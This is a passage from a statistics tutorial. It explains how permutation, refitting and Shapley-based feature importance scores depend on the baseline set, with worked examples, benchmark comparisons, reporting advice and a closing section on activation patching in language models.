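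With refitted models and squared loss, X1 scores 0 when the baseline set is empty and 0.25, the whole variance of Y, when the set is {X2}. If the data also contain an unrelated coin flip X3, X1 still scores 0 over {X3}. Enlarging the baseline set therefore raises X1's score only if the set includes X2.

X1 scores exactly zero only if X2 is fair. If X2 is 1 in 60 percent of tosses, the chance that Y is 1 is 60 percent when X1 is 0 and 40 percent when X1 is 1. X1 alone then explains 4 percent of the variance of Y (0.01 of 0.25). An analyst who screens variables one at a time could easily discard X1.

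Ewald and colleagues pair this example with its opposite, in which Y equals X1 and X2 is X1 plus a little noise. X2 predicts Y well by itself but adds nothing to X1. The bicycle data contain a similar case. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that LOCI and conditional SAGE gave the year a positive score, while PFI and LOCO gave it about zero, and they argue that the year is unimportant. But the data set, as Ewald and colleagues used it, also records the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year. The year can therefore help predict rentals by itself and still add nothing to the other features.

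### What a nonzero or a zero score implies

Ewald and colleagues worked out when we can draw conclusions about dependence in the data from a score. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, and associated if it does. In the table, an "optimal" model predicts the true mean of Y for squared loss or the true probabilities for cross-entropy. "Optimal for cross-entropy" includes only models that predict the true probabilities. The same requirement applies to refitted models.

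| Score of X_j | Association with Y that it concerns | Nonzero implies association if | Zero implies independence if |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | By itself | X_j is independent of the other features given Y | The model is optimal for cross-entropy, and X_j is independent of the other features, both overall and given Y |
| v({j}), marginal draws | By itself | The model is optimal and X_j is independent of the other features | The model is optimal for cross-entropy and X_j is independent of the other features |
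| v({j}), conditional draws, or LOCI | By itself | The model is optimal | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| CFI | Given all the other features | Always | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| v(D) − v(D∖{j}), conditional draws, or LOCO | Given all the other features | The model is optimal | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| RFI given G | Given G | X_j is independent of the features outside G, given G and Y | The model is optimal for cross-entropy, and X_j is independent of the features outside G given G, with and without Y |
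| v(G ∪ {j}) − v(G), conditional draws or refitting | Given G | The model is optimal | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| SAGE value, conditional draws | Given at least one set | The model is optimal | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |

A SAGE value of zero in the last row implies that the feature is independent of Y given every set of other features. Ewald and colleagues offer no rule for SAGE values computed with marginal draws. The right-hand column requires cross-entropy because squared loss misses a variable that affects only the spread of Y.

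A nonzero CFI implies that X_j is associated with Y given the other features. To prove this, suppose that X_j is independent of Y given the other features. CFI keeps the other features and the target, and replaces X_j with a draw from its distribution given those features. The real X_j has this same distribution and, by assumption, no further connection to Y, so the altered rows have the same joint distribution as the real rows. Any model, good or bad, therefore has the same expected loss on both, and CFI is zero. The proof requires the draws to come from the correct conditional distribution.

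The same reasoning shows why PFI needs an extra assumption. Shuffling makes X_j independent of the target and the other features jointly. If the real X_j is independent only of Y, the shuffled rows can still have a different distribution from the real ones. In the exclusive-or example, X1 is independent of Y and of X2 separately, but given Y, X1 and X2 determine each other. Shuffling X1 breaks this relationship and makes PFI positive. The assumption in the table rules out such cases, but it is rarely realistic. In the bicycle data, it would require temperature to be unrelated to season among days with the same number of rentals.

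Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a related advantage of CFI, which they call double robustness. If a feature adds nothing beyond the other features, its estimated score approaches zero as the sample grows, provided that either the prediction model or the sampler is consistent. They also prove that with squared loss and an optimal model, CFI is exactly twice LOCO. The choice between the two then depends on which the analyst can estimate more reliably, a conditional distribution or a second prediction model.

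For the question about a variable by itself, LOCI is usually easier than conditional draws, which require the joint distribution of all the other features given that variable. For a set G, conditional draws become easier as G grows, because fewer features remain to fill in, but refitting takes more computation.

Ewald and colleagues applied these rules to the LOCO scores of their bicycle forest and concluded that at least the weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are each associated with rentals given all the other features. This conclusion assumes that the full and refitted forests are optimal. The full forest explained 90 percent of the variance in the test data, but that doesn't establish how close it was to the best possible model.

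### A dispute over marginal draws

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reject the table's reading of PFI and marginal SAGE as measures of what a feature tells us by itself. They assume that Y = m(X) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the features and has mean zero, so that m is the optimal model for squared loss. Shuffling X_j then raises the loss by

PFI = E[ (m(X) − m(X̃_j, X_rest))² ]

where X̃_j is the shuffled value and X_rest holds the other features. This is zero only if shuffling X_j never changes the prediction. Under their assumptions, that happens exactly when X_j adds nothing to the other features. PFI for an optimal model therefore detects the same features as LOCO, although it gives them different scores.

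They claim the same equivalence for marginal SAGE, including v({j}) with marginal draws, but as explained earlier, only half of the claim holds. A nonzero score from an optimal model shows that X_j adds information to the other features. In the earlier example Y = 0.5·X1 − X2, with a correlation of 0.5 between the features, X1 scores −0.25 when restored alone. If the features are normally distributed, X1 is independent of Y, so the score shows that X1 matters once X2 is known, not that X1 alone is associated with Y.

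The exclusive-or example contradicts the other half of the claim. The optimal model's prediction, averaged over a random X2, is 0.5 for either value of X1. Restoring X1 alone therefore scores zero, even though X1 determines Y once X2 is known. Flipping Y at random in 10 percent of rows brings the example within the paper's assumptions for classification, and the score is still zero. So a zero for v({j}) with marginal draws is not evidence that the other features can replace X_j.

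### Whether this model uses the feature

With marginal draws, a nonzero score over any baseline set shows that the fixed model uses the feature, at least on the altered inputs. A zero score does not show that the model ignores the feature. For example, an exclusive-or model of two coin flips uses both coins, but each scores zero when restored alone. PFI avoids this problem by leaving the other coin unchanged, so it is the better first test.

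PFI can still miss a feature that the model uses even though it doesn't help predict the target, such as the irrelevant X4 in the earlier model with the added term 2·x4. An auditor can detect this by comparing predictions instead of losses. If X4 has variance one, shuffling it changes the prediction by 2·(X4 − X̃4), which has an average square of 8. Burk and colleagues distinguish such measures of a model's output from scores based on its loss. Output measures show which features change the predictions, but not whether those changes make the predictions more accurate.

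### Tracing information through a model

An auditor may know that a model uses zip code but not how much of zip code's score comes from its association with ethnicity. The DEDACT decomposition by König and colleagues can trace a feature's direct importance back to other variables, or trace a variable's associative importance forward to the features that carry its information into the model. The auditor needs data on ethnicity for this, but the model need not use it as an input.

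To find how much of a feature's PFI comes from a variable Z:

1. Shuffle the feature, leave the others intact, and record the loss.
2. Replace the shuffled values with draws from the feature's distribution given Z, and record the loss again.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first.

If Z is unrelated to the feature, the draws are no better than shuffled values, and the result is zero. If Z determines the feature, the draws restore it completely, and the result equals the full PFI. The formal definition, called "DI from", also allows smaller baseline sets.

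To find how much of Z's information enters through a group of features K:

1. Perturb all the features and record the loss.
2. Redraw the features in K given Z, keep the others perturbed, and record the loss again.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first.

This is "AI via". It can also start from features that the auditor has already redrawn given some context variables. When K contains all the features, the result is the full associative importance of Z.

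For example, suppose the model 2·x1 + x2 predicts Y perfectly without receiving Z. All three variables are normal with mean zero and variance one, Z has a correlation of 0.5 with each feature, and the features are related only through Z. The PFI of X1 is 8. Drawing X1 given Z leaves a loss of 6, which is the relative feature importance of X1 given Z. This is the part of the PFI that Z cannot explain, and the remaining 2 come from Z.

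In the other direction, perturbing both features gives a loss of 12, and redrawing both given Z lowers it to 7.5. The associative importance of Z is therefore 4.5. Redrawing only X1 lowers the loss to 8, and redrawing only X2 lowers it to 9.5. Dividing the 4.5 between the two features again requires a choice of baseline:

| How the auditor scores each path | Through X1 | Through X2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
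| Opened alone | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Opened after the other | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

König and colleagues offer a fast version and one based on Shapley values. For conditional SAGE, the fast version scores each path after all the others, which captures interactions between paths. When paths carry overlapping information, as they do here, the fast version scores both too low. The number of extra evaluations grows with d² for d features and variables, and the Shapley version also needs many random orders.

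The main illustration is a simulated diagnosis of prostate cancer. The training labels partly reflect a blood marker, prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which wrongly influenced the diagnoses. To avoid this bias, the modeller leaves PSA out and trains the model only on another biomarker and how much each patient cycles. But cycling is associated with PSA, so the model uses it as a substitute. Decomposing PSA's associative importance shows that information about PSA enters the model through the cycling feature. Decomposing cycling's PFI traces all of it to PSA, which suggests removing cycling from the model.

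A second simulation imitates census data. Race and sex affect income both directly and through variables such as occupation and marital status, while age affects it only through variables such as education and working hours. The Shapley version correctly identified which features carried each attribute's information. König and colleagues made both simulations linear with Gaussian noise so that the conditional distributions would be easy to estimate. The simulations show that the method can recover known paths when the draws are accurate, but it has not been tested on real patient or census records. On such data, redrawing some features given Z while others stay perturbed can also produce combinations that never occur.

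The traced amounts measure association, not causation. In the worked example, any variable with the same joint distribution as Z would get the same scores, whether it affected X1, was affected by it, or shared a cause with it.

### Dropping several features

A LOCO score near zero means that the analyst could drop that feature and keep the rest. It does not mean that the analyst could drop every feature with a score near zero. Suppose Y = 2·X1 + 2·X2 + 3·X3, where every feature has variance one, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.99, and X3 is independent of both. Dropping either X1 or X2 costs only 0.08 of the variance of 24.92, because the other feature replaces it. Dropping both costs 15.92:

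v(D) − v(D∖{1, 2}) = [v(D) − v(D∖{1})] + [v(D∖{1}) − v(D∖{1, 2})] = 0.08 + 15.84

The second term is the score of X2 over a baseline set that no longer contains X1. A list of LOCO scores does not include this score.

Scores of exactly zero are a safer basis for dropping features than small scores. If every combination of feature values can occur and the optimal prediction doesn't change when X1 or X2 varies alone, it depends on neither, and the analyst can drop both. But estimated scores are never precise enough to distinguish an exact zero from 0.08 out of 24.92 with certainty.

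To check, the analyst can either refit the model without the whole group and compare the losses, or drop one feature at a time and recompute the remaining scores after each removal. For the 12 bicycle features, one round of LOCO needs 12 refits besides the full model. Continuing until no features remain needs 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 refits in total.

Refitting is expensive for large models, so companies look for cheaper screens. Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FORTE*, describe a system that Pinterest uses to remove features from the models that recommend images to its users. The procedure has several stages:

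1. Shuffle or blank out each feature separately, every day, and select those whose loss consistently does little harm to the model's accuracy.
2. Build nested sets of these candidates and perturb each set jointly.
3. Retrain the model without each set that passes.
4. Give the retrained models to some users for several weeks and compare them with the current model.
5. Remove a feature from the data pipeline once no other model needs it.

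A test on 1.5 million examples shows why the joint stage is necessary. Arun and colleagues took 189 groups of features that had each passed the individual test for one of a ranking model's predictions. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The changes in AUC from shuffling each group separately summed to a gain of 6.554 percent, but shuffling all the groups together raised AUC by only 3.084 percent. The gain peaked at 3.899 percent with 64 groups shuffled and then declined as more were added, so the model relied on some of the later groups once the earlier ones were shuffled.

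The order also mattered. Only 53 of the 176 groups with a positive individual score improved AUC in all 20 random orders. The estimate for all the groups together was much more precise than those for single groups, which supports testing the set that the company plans to remove.

A set that looks removable for one prediction can be essential for another. Shuffling the same 189 groups together lowered accuracy by 3.769 percent on a different measure, for predicting whether users click through to a page.

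Perturbation and retraining still did not reveal a problem in a second model, which scores how relevant an image is to a search and uses 111 features. Sets of 32, 48 and 59 features all passed both stages, and retraining without them changed accuracy by at most about 0.001. In the test with real users, removing 59 features worsened one of the secondary measures that Pinterest monitors, so the company removed 48. Pinterest also removed eight features from the ranking model after a three-week test found no significant decline in the engagement measures. This cut the model's trainable parameters by 29.9 percent.

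These are one company's results for its own models. The joint perturbation uses marginal or fixed replacements, which can create unrealistic inputs. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this and treat perturbation as a screen before the tests with users. They also note that scoring features individually can miss those that matter only through interactions.

### Whether features are needed, and whether they are enough

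The two extreme baseline sets correspond to older questions about whether a cause is necessary and whether it is sufficient. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) calls a feature necessary if removing it changes the model's decision, and sufficient if introducing it does. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) applies the terms to sets of features for a single prediction. Keeping a sufficient set preserves the model's output, and removing a necessary set makes the output uninformative.

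The same distinction applies to average losses. A set S is enough if v(S) = v(D), meaning that restoring S alone recovers everything. It is needed in the strong sense if v(D∖S) = 0, meaning that restoring all the other features recovers nothing. In the exclusive-or example, each coin is needed but neither is enough. If Y depends only on a quantity that two identical features both carry, then with refitted models either copy is enough and neither is needed. In both examples, the pair is needed and enough.

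If S is enough, meaning v(S) = v(D), the analyst can drop the features outside S because they add nothing to it. With an optimal model for cross-entropy and conditional draws, this equality holds exactly when Y is independent of the remaining features given S. Most features are neither fully needed nor enough on their own, and their scores over the two extreme baseline sets show how far they are from being needed and from being enough.

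The match with causal definitions is only partial. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) uses two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity measures how often the outcome would disappear without the cause, among cases where both are present. The probability of sufficiency measures how often introducing the cause would produce the outcome, among cases where both are absent.

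For a coin in the exclusive-or example, both probabilities are 1. If X1 and Y are both 0, X2 must also be 0, so changing X1 to 1 always makes Y equal to 1. Yet X1 scores zero when restored alone, because X2 is then random, whereas the probability of sufficiency is calculated with X2 at its actual value in each case. A claim that a feature is "sufficient" therefore needs to specify what happens to the other features.

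## Checking whether a ranking depends on the baseline set

The worked examples so far used formulas chosen so that different baseline sets would give different results. There is little evidence on whether fitted models behave the same way. Ewald and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the literature had no extensive benchmark of importance methods. Many of the comparisons that do exist change both the baseline set and the treatment of the missing features at once, so a reader can't tell which change affected a feature's rank.

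### Comparisons on simulated and real data

PFI and LOCO ranked the features of the bicycle forest differently, but both score each feature over a baseline set of all the others, so the difference comes from shuffling versus refitting, not from the baseline set. Even their agreement was weak. Their top six lists shared at least four features, but two random lists of six from the 12 features would share three on average. Two of the shared features, humidity and the number of days since the start of the record, are missing from the six that Ewald and colleagues later single out based on LOCO.

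Their simulation with five features does isolate the baseline set. X1, X3 and X5 are independent normal variables with variance one. X2 is a nearly exact copy of X1, and X4 is X3 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target is

Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 + noise

They trained a linear model with all pairwise products and a random forest on 7,000 rows, and scored the features on another 3,000 with squared loss. Both models explained more than 99 percent of the variance. Three of the scores use the same model and the same conditional draws and differ only in the baseline set: v({j}), conditional SAGE, and v(D) − v(D∖{j}). LOCI and LOCO are a similar pair for refitted models. With a perfect learner, the formula for Y gives these exact values:

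| Feature | Restored alone | Shapley average | Over all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2, each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| X4 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| X5 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.01 |

The fitted models followed this pattern. Scores for features restored alone identified X3, X4 and X5, as did conditional SAGE, while scores for features restored after all the others identified only X5. Ewald and colleagues describe X5 as the only feature associated with Y given the rest, but by their formula X4 also has a unique contribution, 1 percent of X5's, which is easy to miss on a chart scaled to the largest score. X3, X4 and X5 are almost tied when restored alone, so any ranking among them from 3,000 rows would mostly reflect noise.

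The results also depended on the model. With marginal draws, the forest's SAGE scores were similar to those from conditional draws, but most of the linear model's features had negative scores. SAGE values add up to the total recovery, so the scores of the linear model's other features must have added up to more than that total.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by keeping the quantity they wanted to measure and changing how they estimated it. They used ten normal features in a row, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours that weakens with distance, and the target

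Y = X0 + 2·X1 − X4² + X7·X8

The experiments used gradient boosting fitted to 5,000 samples, and each was repeated with at least 50 random seeds. LOCO, CFI and v(D) − v(D∖{j}) with conditional draws gave similar results after rescaling, although only LOCO refits the model. On the bicycle data, methods that score each feature given all the others also produced similar rankings, with more variation between seeds when the model was refitted. PFI, which shuffles the feature, ranked the relevant features differently from LOCO, which refits the model without it.

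The formula also allows an exact comparison of the two extreme baseline sets. With a perfect learner, the highest-scoring features when each is restored alone are X1 (6.76), X0 (4.84), X2 (2.47) and X4 (2.20). When each is restored after all the others, the order is X1 (1.88), X4 (1.44), X0 (0.64), then X7 and X8 (0.47 each), and the other five features score zero. X2 doesn't appear in the formula, but it ranks third when restored alone because it is correlated with X0 and X1. Once they are restored, it scores zero.

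The oldest of these comparisons is the one that Covert and colleagues published with SAGE in 2020. They drew several thousand subsets of features for each of five data sets and retrained a model on every subset. Then they correlated the performance of each retrained model with the sum of the scores of its features:

| Method | Bank marketing | Bike demand | Credit quality | Breast cancer genes | Handwritten digits |
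|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one feature (LOCI) | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| All but one feature (LOCO) | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |
| PFI | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |

The first two rows come from refitted models, so the baseline set accounts for the gap between them. LOCO did slightly better on two data sets and failed on the other three. For the digits, Covert and colleagues explain that removing one pixel has a negligible effect on a retrained model, so the scores are meaningless. PFI and SAGE differ in the baseline sets and in whether they average the predictions first, yet their correlations are never more than 0.003 apart. They could still rank the features differently, because the test compares each method with the performance of subsets, and two different rankings can do equally well on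 it.

The software paper by Burk and colleagues reports several scores for one simulated data set with 5,000 rows. The target is 2·x1 + x3 plus noise, x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, and x4 is unrelated to the other variables. PFI and LOCO again used the same baseline set, but for a random forest, PFI ranked the features x1, x3, x2, x4, while LOCO ranked them x1, x3, x4, x2. The rankings differ only in the order of x2 and x4, the two features that are not in the formula.

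The second oddity in the LOCO result is that the package's test gave the irrelevant x4 a p-value of about 10⁻³³. A default setting of the forest is probably the cause. At each split, the forest considers a random subset of the available features, and the subset's size is the square root of their number, rounded down. The forest therefore considers two features per split when it has four and only one when it has three, so removing any feature, even a useless one, also changes how the forest trains.

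Burk and colleagues ran a larger benchmark with 25 replications, but it compares software packages that implement the same method. The packages mostly agreed. On the bicycle data, however, two gave different CFI scores for the year and working-day features, probably because their samplers treated integer-coded categories as normally distributed.

### How noisy the rankings are

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how well estimated scores match the true ones. They compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of gradient boosting and a penalised linear regression. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that predicts from labelled example rows without further training. Their 48 simulated settings varied the number of rows (200 or 1,000), the number of features (10 or 50), the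 correlation and the formula, and they repeated each setting 50 times.

The study computed LOCI, LOCO and conditional SAGE and compared each with its own true values, so it doesn't measure how far the ranking changes from one baseline set to another. SAGE also keeps the fitted model, while the other two refit it, and its results cover only the settings with ten features.

Estimation error alone can make two rankings differ noticeably, even when the true rankings are identical. With a linear formula, the rankings from XGBoost, a boosting method, had an average rank correlation with the true ranking of 0.71 for LOCI and 0.88 for LOCO. For TabPFN-3, the correlations were 0.83 for LOCI and 0.92 for LOCO. Some of the error comes from features whose true scores are equal, because the estimates still place one above another.

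Refitting on a single feature was especially unreliable. In settings where the target consisted only of products, every feature restored alone had a true score of zero, but the absolute values of XGBoost's estimates added up to 6.5 times the variance of the target, compared with 0.07 times for TabPFN-3. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosting methods on all the features and reused those settings for single-feature models, which can make those models overfit. They warn that separate tuning could change the comparison.

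### Two measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If δ_j is the difference between the two ranks of feature j, and no features are tied, it is

1 − 6·Σ δ_j² / [ d·(d² − 1) ]

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To compute it, the analyst gives tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, then takes the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is undefined if all the features in either list have the same score.

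Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear among the first k in both rankings, divided by k. It suits an analyst who will act only on the top few features. Two random rankings of d features have an average overlap of k/d, so an overlap value is hard to interpret without knowing d.

Irrelevant features can inflate the rank correlation. Suppose four of ten features matter and appear in opposite orders under two baseline sets, while the other six score exactly zero under both. The correlation is still 0.85, because both rankings separate the four from the six. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave irrelevant features out of the correlation for this reason. On real data nobody knows which features are irrelevant, but an analyst can leave out those whose scores are indistinguishable from zero under every baseline set and report how many were left out.

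### The procedure

1. Fix the model, the held-out rows, the loss and the replacement rule, including whether to average the predictions before computing the loss.
2. Score every feature alone, over all the others, and averaged over all baseline sets, using the same function v throughout.
3. Rank the features by each of the three scores, and compute the rank correlation and top-k overlap for each pair of rankings.
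4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random draws, then with new splits of the data into training and test rows.
5. For features whose rank changes by more than the noise, score pairs of features to find out why.

Comparing scores from standard software can break the first rule without warning. PFI computes the loss for each perturbed row, while SAGE averages the predictions first, so their scores differ in how the loss is calculated as well as in the baseline set. An analyst who uses SAGE for the average over baseline sets should also compute v({j}) and v(D) − v(D∖{j}) from SAGE's value function.

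The scores below are invented. They belong to an imaginary model of apartment rents with five features, and the ranks are in brackets.

| Feature (invented scores) | Restored alone | Shapley average | Over all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 30 (1) | 20 (1) | 10 (4) |
| Number of rooms | 26 (2) | 16 (2) | 6 (5) |
| Age of the building | 12 (3) | 12 (4) | 12 (3) |
| Lift | 4 (4) | 13 (3) | 22 (1) |
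| Storey | 2 (5) | 11 (5) | 20 (2) |
| Sum | 74 | 72 | 70 |

Between the first and last columns, the ranks differ by 3, 3, 0, 3 and 3. The squares add up to 36, so the rank correlation is

1 − 6·36 / (5·24) = 1 − 1.8 = −0.8

The average score has a correlation of 0.9 with the score for restoring a feature alone and −0.6 with the score for restoring it on top of all the others. The top-two overlap with the average is 1 for the first score and 0 for the second. An analyst who compared only the first two columns would conclude that the baseline set hardly matters.

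### Telling reversals from noise

Redrawing the random replacements with the same model and rows shows how much the scores vary from draw to draw. More repeats reduce this variation. Using new splits, and retraining the model on each, also shows how much the scores depend on the rows and the training. If a reversal appears in every set of draws for one model but not across splits, it is specific to that model. Models with nearly equal accuracy can rely on different features, as in the earlier example of two ways to weight an exact copy.

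A reversal in the order of two features is real if the difference between their scores is reliably positive over one baseline set and reliably negative over the other. Rank changes alone can't establish this, since a tiny change in score can move a feature several places.

The usual standard error is too small for repeated splits because the splits share training rows. Burk and colleagues implement a correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio. If a quantity has standard deviation s over J splits, its corrected standard error is

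s·√(1/J + n_test/n_train)

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training rows in each split. With 15 splits that use two thirds of the rows for training, the corrected interval is almost three times as wide as the usual one. Burk and colleagues cite recommendations of 10 to 15 resampled data sets for PFI, or 25 with nine tenths of the rows for training. They add that the corrected intervals are still imperfect and that researchers have tested them mainly for PFI, so their use for other baseline sets is an extrapolation.

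Suppose the invented rent scores are averages over 15 such splits. The table lists three differences, with invented standard deviations and 95 percent intervals:

| Difference | Mean | s | Usual interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area minus lift, alone | 26 | 5 | 23.2 to 28.8 | 17.9 to 34.1 |
| Lift minus area, over all the others | 12 | 4 | 9.8 to 14.2 | 5.5 to 18.5 |
| Age minus area, over all the others | 2 | 3 | 0.3 to 3.7 | −2.8 to 6.8 |

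The reversal between floor area and the lift is clear. Age also overtakes floor area, but this could be noise because the corrected interval includes zero, whereas the usual interval would have excluded it. With 12 features there are 66 pairs to compare, and some will appear to reverse by chance unless the analyst chooses a few in advance or adjusts for the number of tests.

### Finding the cause with pairs

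For features i and j and a baseline set B without them, the joint contribution beyond their separate ones is

c(i, j | B) = v(B ∪ {i, j}) − v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B ∪ {j}) + v(B)

When B is empty, this is the quantity c from the first section, which is positive for interaction and negative for redundancy. In the rent example, restoring area and rooms together recovers 36, so c is 36 − 30 − 26 = −20. Restoring lift and storey together recovers 24, so c is 24 − 4 − 2 = 18. A high storey raises the rent in a building with a lift and lowers it in one without. For all other pairs, c is zero.

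A c near zero can still hide both causes, which the decomposition by König and colleagues separates for refitted models and squared loss.

Computing c both with an empty B and with every other feature in B helps because either choice alone can miss a group of more than two features. If the target is the product of three independent features with mean zero, restoring any two of them recovers nothing, so c is zero with an empty B but equals the whole recovery when B contains the third feature. If three features are exact copies and the models are refitted, c is negative with an empty B but zero when B contains the third copy.

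The pairs also show which features to group for a more stable ranking. With area and rooms as one group and the lift and the storey as another, the first group scores 36, the second 24 and age 12, whether each is restored alone or after all the others.

### Negative scores

A negative score means that restoring the feature raised the loss. The first thing to check is whether it is distinguishable from zero, since about half the estimates for a useless feature can fall below zero by chance. If it is, the baseline set helps to narrow down the cause:

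- A feature that scores below zero alone but above zero over all the others often has a partner whose effect it normally offsets. The cancelling terms in the linear model of Ewald and colleagues had this effect.
- A feature that scores below zero over all the others makes the full model worse on the test rows, usually because the model learned a false pattern from it.
- With refitted models, a negative score can mean that the smaller or larger model overfitted, as happened to boosting on single features.

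Negative scores should keep their sign in the ranking. Sorting by absolute value would put a harmful feature next to a useful one.

### When the rankings should agree

All baseline sets give a feature the same score if v is additive, meaning that v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is the same for every S without j. Covert and colleagues note that this holds only in very simple cases. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give the example of independent features with additive effects, under squared loss and a perfect learner. In that case, any difference between the three rankings is estimation error, so simulating such data is a good test of the analyst's code.

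Rankings can agree without additivity. With only two features, the two extreme scores always give the same order, because restoring the other feature first changes both features' scores by the same amount, c. A reversal therefore requires at least three features. With any number of features, i outranks j when each is scored with all the others already restored exactly when the model does better without j than without i, or v(D∖{j}) > v(D∖{i}).

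Comparing the sums of the scores with the total recovery is a poor test of additivity. In the rent example, the sums are 74 and 70 and the total is 72, so the scores look almost additive. They look that way because the redundancy of −20 and the interaction of 18 nearly cancel in the sums, even though each reverses part of the ranking.

### What to report

Another analyst can reproduce a ranking only if the report includes the following:

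- **Model:** its type, settings and test loss, and whether the scores describe one fitted model or an average over several.
- **Data:** the number of training and test rows, and how the analyst divided them.
- **Loss:** the loss function, and whether it applies to each perturbed row or to averaged predictions.
- **Baseline set:** empty, a named set, all the other features, or an average with its weights, number of random orders and stopping rule.
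- **Missing features:** the fixed value, type of random draw or conditional sampler, and the number of draws per row. For refitted models, also whether the analyst tuned each one separately.
- **Groups:** which features the analyst perturbed and restored together.
- **Scores:** the values and their units as well as the ranks, including negative ones, and any rescaling.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of repeated draws and splits, and how the analyst calculated the intervals.
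- **Agreement:** the rank correlation and top-k overlap between baseline sets, the value of k, and the treatment of ties and irrelevant features.
- **Software:** the package, its version and the random seeds.

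## Restoring components inside a neural network

Researchers who study how language models work also perturb and restore components inside the model, rather than features of its input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. Each of these components outputs a list of numbers called its activation. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its activation on a different text and measures how the prediction changes.

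### Patching in both directions

The method needs two prompts with different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt, with the answer "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one, with the answer "Rome". To restore a component alone:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all the activations.
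2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved clean one.
4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3.

The component can be an attention head, a whole layer, or one of the finer units that a sparse autoencoder extracts (explained below). To score a component when all the others are already restored, the researcher copies its corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the correct behaviour disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and they call the reverse, copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, denoising.

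The corrupted prompt serves the same purpose as the donor row in the earlier sections, except that the researcher chooses it deliberately. Patching then reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the prompts. A component that makes the model answer with a city scores zero, because the answer to both prompts is a city.

Zhang and Nanda measure success with logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The logit difference LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the recovery of a patched run is

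(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Recovery is 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run. Suppose LD is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If restoring a head alone raises LD from −4 to 0, the head scores 0.5. If corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers LD from 4 to 2, recovery is still 0.75, so the head scores only 0.25 when it is restored after all the others.

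### When both components are needed, or either is enough

Suppose that the answer depends on two components, A and B, and neither affects the other. The recovery for each set of clean components is then:

| Clean components | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If two components are both needed, restoring either one scores 0 on its own and 1 when the other has already been restored. This is the extreme case of interaction. In the extreme case of redundancy, where either component is enough, the scores are reversed, with 1 for restoring a component on its own and 0 for restoring it after the other. The Shapley value averages the two scores, so it gives each component 0.5 in both cases.

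Copying clean activations into the corrupted run therefore misses components that work only together, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run misses components that have a substitute. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two cases as an AND gate and an OR gate, and stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Using both directions still misses a component that works only with another and also has a substitute, such as the copied X2 in the earlier example, which scored zero at both extremes.

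### Components run in sequence

An important difference between network components and input features is that the components run one after another. Changing an early activation also changes the later ones computed from it, whereas shuffling one column of a data set leaves the other columns unchanged.

Take a chain in which A feeds B and only B affects the answer. Restoring A in the corrupted run makes B compute its clean activation too, so A scores 1 alone. Corrupting A in the clean run ruins B, so A also scores 1 over B. The scores change if the researcher overwrites B as well, to keep it at the value it had before A changed:

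| Score | B recomputes | B held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B over A | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 |
| A over B | 1 | 0 |

When a researcher restores input features one at a time in a given order, their scores always add up to the total recovery. In the middle column, the scores for A alone and B over A add up to 2, although the total is 1. The rule fails here because restoring A "alone" also makes B clean. Holding B fixed makes the scores add up to 1 again, but A's score then measures only its direct effect on the answer, which is zero.

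A late component can also receive a high score for computation done by earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and use random words as the corrupted prompts. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the clean run shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Restoring one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps.

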